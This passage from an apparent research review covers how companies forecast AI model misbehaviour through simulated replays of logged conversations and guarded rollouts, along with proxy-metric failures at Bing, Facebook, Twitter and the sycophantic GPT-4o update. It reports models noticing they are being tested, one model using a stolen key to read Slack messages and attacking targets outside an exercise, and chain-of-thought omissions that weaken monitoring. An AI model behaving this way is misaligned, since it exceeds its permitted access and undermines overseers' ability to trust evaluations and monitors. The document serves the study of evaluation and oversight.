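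OpenAI has another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that the same command gets the same answer and a service that failed then fails again
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands
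- a searchable store of past tool calls and their results
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything

To measure realism, a GPT-5.4 judge compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and picked which it thought was real. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. In simulations of GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones.

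The 49.5% figure depends on the judge. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also tuning the judge to be harder to fool. In the two releases where GPT-5.6 was the judge, it picked the simulated version about 42% of the time. The lower rate could mean a better judge or a less convincing simulation, and the published figures don't separate the two.

### Forecasts for later releases

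OpenAI has used the method for several releases since. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused a false alarm, and promised to investigate. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that a company without time to investigate a flaw in its alignment test has to assume the worst until it does. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had underestimated the rate of fabrication by a factor of 2.5, which supports the objection.

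The real rates for GPT-5.5 could have settled the matter, but by the time they were available, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the old forecasts. The fifth step of the method, checking after release, therefore failed for that model. The GPT-5.6 card says OpenAI will prioritize this step in future.

That card also contains the best evidence so far for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.6. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6, so the prediction was not based purely on the old model's log.

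### Using public conversations instead

Only OpenAI can rerun its private conversations. To test whether outsiders could do something similar, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

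Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too low to compare successive versions of a model. Rerunning WildChat conversations did produce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although chats from 2023 could not have contained this behaviour.

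For six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools, the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders also can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on what the model was unsure of.

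A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool. Petri uses one model to generate long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour in another, rather than rerunning logged conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

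Sheahan and Carroll don't know why two such different methods agree. Ordinary chat may reveal a general quality that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise a test

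Unlike a click model, which gives the same query the same score whether or not it is being tested, a language model may infer from its input that it is in a test and behave differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training run in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 2% of test transcripts at an early stage and 20.6% at a later one.

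Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. First, they showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, by OpenAI's account, 5.1% of simulated ones. It recognised many of the tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

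Second, they searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8% of transcripts from traditional alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. Third, they searched for any reasoning about graders or monitoring, which appeared in 62 to 76% of the alignment test transcripts and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

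The close match is partly due to the test's design. Everything a simulated chat contains, up to the last user message, comes from a real conversation, so there are few signs that it is a test. The comparison was also easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

None of these measures directly shows that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The first measures whether a copy of the model can recognize a test when asked, but the model may never consider the question unprompted. The other two detect only what the model writes down. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo gave this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude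 Opus 4.6.

A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which other models played all the tools. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It also often considered that the environment might be fake, and was sometimes right. The institute points out that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

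OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6's, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Minor flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 to 13.6% with Astra, though Astra searched for credentials more often.

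However, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated tools add text that no real system produced, so a model has more to notice than in a simulated chat. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. Astra's own rate in real Codex use would be a fairer comparison. OpenAI relies more on its realism test, in which the judge chose Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6, and Astra may have noticed different things. OpenAI found almost no difference between real and simulated traffic on a related measure, reasoning about graders or monitoring.

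Astra might have done better because it suspected it was being tested, a suspicion it voiced in about 5,200 tasks. For this to explain the whole gap of 39 flags, Astra would have had to hold back a severe action in about 0.75% of those tasks, roughly 12 times its overall rate. That is possible if tempting tasks are also the ones that look like tests, but it isn't the obvious explanation. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Neither calculation accounts for suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

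According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The monitor reads both the chain of thought and the actions, so leaving that information out may lead to fewer flags for the same conduct. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues more broadly that the system card presents some behaviours as good news about Astra's alignment when they may be warning signs. Missing reasoning probably matters less for the severe flags, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions from the actions alone. But OpenAI concedes that subtler misconduct can look like an honest mistake without the reasoning, so the drop in minor flags is harder to interpret.

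## Guarded rollouts

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that a small guarded rollout reveals what the records don't show, such as how people react to a new model's replies. Companies build these rollouts from six parts, though they leave some out in many releases.

| Part | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The candidate processes real requests, but users don't get its answers | Does it run properly under real load? |
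| Canary release | A tiny share of users gets the candidate, often for minutes or hours | Is anything badly broken? |
| A/B test | Random groups use the old and new versions, usually for a week or more | Is it better, and does it make anything else worse? |
| Ramp | The candidate's share grows in steps | How many more people can the company expose now? |
| Automatic stop | Software halts the ramp or orders a rollback when a metric crosses a limit | Has harm appeared since the last decision? |
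| Long-running comparison group | A few percent of users keep the old version for a month or more | Does the effect last? |

### Shadow runs

A shadow run can't harm users, but it can't measure their reactions either. Engineers use it to find crashes, delays and capacity problems.

The capacity that AI agents need is hard to predict because their requests get longer as a task goes on, and they may start several helpers at once or sit idle while a program runs. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on benchmark tasks and reran the recordings at increasing load. Four large models reached only about 60% of the throughput they had reached on public usage data. A company that used the public data to decide how much hardware to buy would have bought too little.

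An agent also needs restraints that an ad ranker doesn't. If the shadow copy could use the same tools as the live version, recipients might get every email twice.

### Canary releases and repeated checks

A canary release exposes a few users to a new version to give early warning of problems. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the method at Netflix. A small random group gets the new version of the app, and a control group gets the existing one. One metric is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Netflix compares the whole range of delays instead of just the average, because a new version can make the longest waits longer without changing the average.

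In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

The older method was slow because an ordinary significance test is valid only if engineers run it once, at a time they chose in advance. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them fluctuates by chance. Each extra check is another opportunity for the difference to cross the significance threshold, and engineers who stop at the first crossing don't see it fall back.

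Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions, testing at the 5% level after every new pair, up to 5,000 observations per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the researchers' sequential test raised none.

A sequential test uses a wider confidence interval, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5% however often the engineers look. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give the version that Uber used for the difference between two averages:

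observed difference ± √{[*V*(*V* + *τ*)/*τ*] × [2 ln(1/*α*) + ln((*V* + *τ*)/*V*)]}

*V* is the square of the standard error and *α* is the permitted false alarm rate. Engineers choose *τ* in advance to reflect the size of effect they expect. With *α* at 5% and *τ* ten times *V*, the interval extends about 3 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. Making it as narrow as an ordinary interval would take about 2.4 times as many users. The wider interval lets engineers stop a serious fault as soon as the evidence is clear.

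The formula assumes independent observations. At Uber, one person might open the app many times, and treating each session as independent produced too many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by dividing users into ten groups and measuring how much the average changed when they left out each group in turn.

A test that stops only when it finds harm could run forever on a harmless version. Netflix therefore also ends the canary once it is confident that any difference between the versions is smaller than a set tolerance. The test still takes longer for rarely used devices, which produce little data. According to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), statistically adjusting for other known influences on the metric shortens canary tests.

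### Guardrail metrics

Zhao and colleagues distinguish a staged rollout, which is used to check whether a feature is doing damage, from an A/B test of whether it is a success. A/B tests usually include guardrail metrics as well.

Engineers set a margin for a guardrail metric, and the candidate passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above minus that margin. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a small test may miss a large one. For example, a streaming service might test a new music recommender that must not reduce podcast listening by more than 1%. The table shows three possible results.

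| Measured change | Standard error | 95% interval | Whole interval above −1%? | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3% | 0.6 | −1.5% to 0.9% | No | No |
| −0.3% | 0.3 | −0.9% to 0.3% | Yes | No |
| −0.3% | 0.1 | −0.5% to −0.1% | Yes | Yes |

The measured drop is the same in each row. In the first row, the test is too small to rule out a drop of more than 1%, so the candidate fails. Four times as many users would halve the standard error, and the candidate would pass, as in the second row. But with the sequential interval of 3 standard errors, the second row's interval would start at about −1.2%, so the candidate would need more users to pass. In the third row, podcast listening almost certainly fell, but by less than the margin.

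Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out Spotify's rule for recommending a release. All four conditions must hold:

- At least one success metric has significantly improved.
- Every guardrail metric has passed its margin test.
- No metric has significantly worsened.
- No check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

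The candidate in the third row would normally fail the third condition. Spotify's margin therefore lets a candidate pass when a loss is uncertain, but not when the test has clearly detected one.

Each additional guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. Tests commonly have 80% power, which means enough users to give a harmless change an 80% chance of passing each guardrail. With ten unrelated guardrails, its chance of passing them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To get an 80% chance of passing all ten guardrails and one success metric, Schultzberg and colleagues would raise the power of each test to 1 − 0.2/11, or about 98%, which takes roughly twice as many users.

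Extra guardrails don't make it easier for a harmful change to pass. If a change cuts podcast listening by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the podcast test, whatever the results of the other tests. Spotify therefore doesn't need to make each guardrail test stricter when it adds more.

An AI developer may want to guard against many kinds of misbehaviour at once. OpenAI's deployment simulation covered 20. If a live test had a guardrail for each kind, and a harmless update had an 80% chance of passing each one, the update would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time, assuming the results were independent. The developer would need a much larger test or fewer guardrails.

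Unlike Spotify, LinkedIn required evidence of harm to block a release, and it monitored over 100 metrics for most experiments. Xu and colleagues explain that a drop in any of a few key metrics was enough to hold back a full release if it was significant at the 5% level. For the others, the system corrected for the number of metrics, so if only one metric among 100 was harmed, it would block the release only if its *p*-value was below 0.001. This rule avoids many false alarms but can miss small harms. Spotify's approach is safer for behaviour that could hurt people, though it needs more users and more time.

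### When the groups are the wrong size

One of Spotify's quality checks compares the number of users in each group with the planned split. A discrepancy too large to be due to chance is called a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually means something is wrong with the experiment itself.

For example, suppose a company splits a million users evenly between two versions of an app. The new version crashes on startup for 1% of its users, before the app can record them. The log contains 500,000 users of the old version and 495,000 of the new one. With a fair split, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million experiments. If the crashes mostly hit old, slow phones, the new version may appear faster because the slowest phones are missing from its results.

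*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* calls a mismatch one of the most useful indicators of data problems. Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its A/B tests, and they used to affect about 10% of the LinkedIn tests that analysed only users who met some condition.

A mismatch can have many causes, and the alert doesn't identify which one is responsible. In a post on its alert system, Microsoft describes a 2020 bug that gave some users duplicate device IDs, which the company was using to assign people to groups. After the fix, those users got new IDs, and a few days later one of the affected product's A/B tests set off a mismatch alert. Until engineers find the cause of such an alert, they have little reason to trust the test's other results.

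### Deciding when to increase the share

Most of LinkedIn's engineers and managers thought that releasing a change to a small share of users was cheap even if the release stayed at that stage for a long time. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a change lowers revenue by 1%. A two-week test on 10% of users would cost 1.4% of a day's revenue and fail to detect the loss, while a two-day test on 50% would cost 1% and detect it. This argument works for losses that add up across users and days, but not for an injury to one person.

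LinkedIn's algorithm multiplies three numbers to calculate the risk of a larger share:

risk = (relative change in the metric, ignoring its sign) × (share of users the change affects) × (share who get the candidate)

If a change moves a metric by 4% for half of all users, the risk of giving it to 10% of that half is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Improvements count as risks too, because LinkedIn had seen apparent improvements turn out badly. The formula sets minimum values for both shares of users, so that a very harmful change counts as risky even if it reaches few people.

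LinkedIn's algorithm recommends the largest step that is at least 83% likely to stay within the risk limit that the metrics' owners set. If every possible step is more than 99% likely to exceed the limit, it recommends stopping. Otherwise it waits for more data, but after seven days without a clear answer it recommends increasing the share. Under Spotify's guardrails, the same lack of evidence would be a reason not to release.

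Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from 484 past experiments. After one day at a 5% share of users, it recommended increasing the share for 58% of them, and it would have recommended the same for all of these after a week. This shows that the recommendations were stable, but not that they were correct, because they were compared only with the algorithm's own later recommendations. Overall, 71% of the experiments reached a 50% share, in about half the time they had originally taken. The algorithm stopped the other 29%, nearly half of them after they had reached 25% of users.

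Uber's example schedule releases the candidate to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users on five successive days. Through the 50% stage, the comparison group is the same size as the candidate's group. If only the candidate's group grew, a larger share of its data would come from later days, and a difference between days could look like an effect of the candidate. Uber's engineers recommend a gradual rollout even after a successful A/B test, since the test may have covered only a few cities.

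Zhao and colleagues compared this kind of fixed timetable with two rules that adapt to the data. The power-based rule sets the rollout share high enough to detect a change of a given size. The risk-based rule expands the rollout as fast as possible while keeping the estimated chance of exceeding a loss limit below 10%. They tested each rule on real Uber data, 200 times with a metric artificially worsened by 5% on average and 200 times with no change.

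| Rule | Hours to detect the harm | Hours to fully release a harmless change | Harmful runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow timetable (1, 5, 20, 50%) | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fast timetable (1, 10, 20, 50%) | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest and exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slow timetable did. On simulated data, though, it exceeded the limit in about 10% of runs, compared with 5% for the slow timetable. Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies start with a timetable, which is easier to understand and safe enough for most purposes. All the rules detected the harm in at least 97% of runs, but they took about two days to detect a 5% change, which is large by commercial standards.

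When Uber's monitoring detects harm, it alerts the developers, and either they or the system can reverse the change. Otherwise the ramp continues to 100%.

A long-running comparison group is useful when a feature's effect may change later. Xu and colleagues recommend one for features that take people time to discover and for those whose effect is expected to fade, such as LinkedIn's suggestions of people to connect with. They also recommend one after a large gain in an important business metric, because the company will build that gain into its financial forecasts.

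### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

AI companies have adopted many of these tools. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and turns features on and off for chosen users. OpenAI was already a customer. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the price was $1.1 billion in stock and that Statsig had 150 employees. Statsig's founder took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex.

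In August 2025, three faults got past Anthropic's canary groups, benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers. The faults were in the systems that run its Claude models, not in the models themselves. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account.

| Fault | Began | Main fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | September 4 |
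| Replies contained stray characters, such as Thai script in English text | August 25 | September 2 |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | August 25–26 | September 4–12, depending on the model |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's main models at the time. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

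Netflix can detect a playback failure in seconds because a video either starts or doesn't. Bad replies from a language model are harder to count. Suppose users complained about 2% of normal replies and 4% of replies to misdirected requests. If 0.8% of requests were misdirected, the overall complaint rate would rise from 2% to only 2.016%, and an A/B test would need about 12 million replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If 16% were misdirected, the test would need about 32,000 replies in each group.

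An A/B test of two versions of the model might have missed the routing fault, because the same system could have misdirected requests from both groups. Routine server maintenance made the fault worse. A guarded rollout can protect users only from changes that go through it, and a company might not think to put server maintenance through a model's release gate.

The third fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, which gave completely wrong results for certain combinations of settings. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

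Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's server change. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

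Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate token method with an exact one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations of the whole model. Although a unit test couldn't judge the quality of a long reply, it might have caught the token fault, since a program can check whether the most likely token is still on the list.

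### Three more changes in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026 that quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes to the product.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. In its tests, results were slightly worse but replies were much faster for most tasks, and the company considered this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

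The second change, on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. When engineers later gave the faulty code and related code to Claude Opus 4.7 for review, it found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

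The third change was an instruction to keep replies short, released on April 16 after several weeks of internal testing. A wider set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. A broader offline check could therefore have caught the problem before release.

Anthropic promised to run wider evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more staff use the public version. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. It didn't publish the size of the steps, the length of the waiting periods, or the results that would stop a rollout.

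One of Anthropic's main difficulties when it began investigating in early March was distinguishing the new complaints from normal variation in feedback. A gradual rollout with randomly chosen groups would have helped, because if half the users had kept the old default, Anthropic could have compared complaints between the two groups. The memory bug would have needed a narrower comparison, limited to sessions idle for more than an hour, because unaffected sessions would have diluted the difference.

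## When the measured outcome misses the harm

A guarded rollout can react only to what the company measures, so it depends on the third premise, that the measured outcomes reflect what matters. Companies rarely measure what they care about directly. A two-week test can't show whether a search engine has served people well or a chatbot has given them good advice, so companies count clicks, revenue, return visits and thumbs-up ratings instead. These proxy metrics can fail in three ways.

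- The proxy moves opposite to the goal. The product gets worse and the number goes up.
- The proxy omits a harm. It may be accurate about what it covers, but the damage is elsewhere.
- Optimising the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Comments may be a good sign of friendly conversation until publishers learn which posts provoke them. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

A company can replace a proxy that moves the wrong way, and it can add a metric for a harm it has left out. A metric that stops tracking the harm once people or training algorithms optimize for it is harder to fix, because its replacement may fail the same way. Adding more users to the test fixes none of these three failures, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

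### A fault that made Bing look better

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged long-term progress by the engine's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so these short-term increases made the bug look like a great success.

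People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked good next to the other results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which increases revenue at first but then drives customers elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

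A search session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the company decides how large the groups are. When a search engine improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually fall because people find answers faster, but they can also fall because people give up.

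Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user to 9.8. The total rises 13% to 22,540, although people are coming back less often.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its main criterion. Kohavi and colleagues advise against judging search experiments by queries alone, or by revenue without other constraints. Their remedy assumes, as they acknowledge, that a better experience eventually brings in more users. No A/B test can check that assumption. Some long-term measures also remain noisy. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer did not narrow the confidence interval for the percentage change.

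A large rise in revenue isn't always caused by a bug. In the later textbook, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi recalls a new layout for ad titles that set off Bing's "too good to be true" alert within hours. The 12% increase was real and worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. Bing replicated it several times without finding significant harm to its key measures of user experience. Bing could not have distinguished this change from the bug by looking at revenue alone.

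The faulty results page was visibly bad, but slower damage is harder to prove. Linden (2012), who worked at Amazon, remembers pop-up ads that won their A/B tests there because they brought in more money in the short term. After that, the people who disliked the ads had to produce the evidence against them. The ads stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue.

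### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. He expected time on the site to fall. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, who saw internal documents, describes the new ranking as an attempt to reverse this decline.

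The new ranking favoured posts likely to produce what Facebook called meaningful social interactions (MSI). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents, lists the points for each kind of interaction.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
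| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A hostile comment could score as much as a friendly one. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive material was doing best. One example was a post mocking white people that drew 16,000 comments, many of them hostile. If all of those comments counted as significant, they would have scored as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers were applied.

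The change worked by Facebook's own metrics. In tests from August 2018, time on the site fell, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. One internal memo reported that people found posts from close contacts more meaningful and more trustworthy. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

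Publishers and political parties had meanwhile adapted to the new ranking. An internal report from April 2019 describes a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The points may have been a fair guide to good conversation until they determined who got an audience and people began writing posts to earn them.

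Much of this evidence is weak on cause and effect. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a political party has an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for its own tone. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and "angry" reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but noted that such posts might have risen regardless of the ranking. The user surveys are harder to dismiss, because the company ran them itself and they contradicted a metric it wanted to believe.

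Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes Facebook as replying that the change put conversations between friends and family first, that research shows such contact is better for people's well-being, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of picking quotations to suggest that every hard question had one right answer. He added that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a company that turns one down isn't ignoring its research. That is fair in general. But Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the ranking change made political and news content on Facebook worse, not that it divided the world. Neither reply addresses what users said in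 the surveys.

Facebook's staff had found that one component of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a long chain of reshares. Early tests found that weakening this component reduced false content about civic affairs and health, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing, but an internal memo records his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The fix would therefore be judged by the same metric it was meant to correct. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

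### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outsiders can sometimes check a ranking system without the company's help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets in random order, without being told which set each tweet came from.

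The algorithm chose tweets that it predicted people would reply to, share or linger over. An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the differences as percentages of political tweets.

| Political tweets that | Chosen by the algorithm | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| were hostile to the author's political opponents | 46% | 38% |

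For every tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both effects are small. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed. The algorithm therefore improved the company's metric while choosing political tweets that users said they wanted less.

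The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose their rankings partly by whether users come back. Participants did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. Showing people what they said they wanted may therefore have introduced a new problem. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones avoided most of this problem.

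The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. The audit does establish that engagement and stated preferences can differ, and that they differ more for politics than for other subjects.

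### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The best-documented proxy failure at an AI company is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI traces the problem to training. For this update, engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably contributed because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Memory made the problem worse in some cases,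 though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on signals of what users like, the honest reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on what users like | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
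| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two separate changes might each move 20% of the weight to what users like. Training starts to favour flattery over the honest reply when the weight on what users like passes one third. Either change alone stays below that threshold, so testing them one at a time reveals no problem, but together they exceed it.

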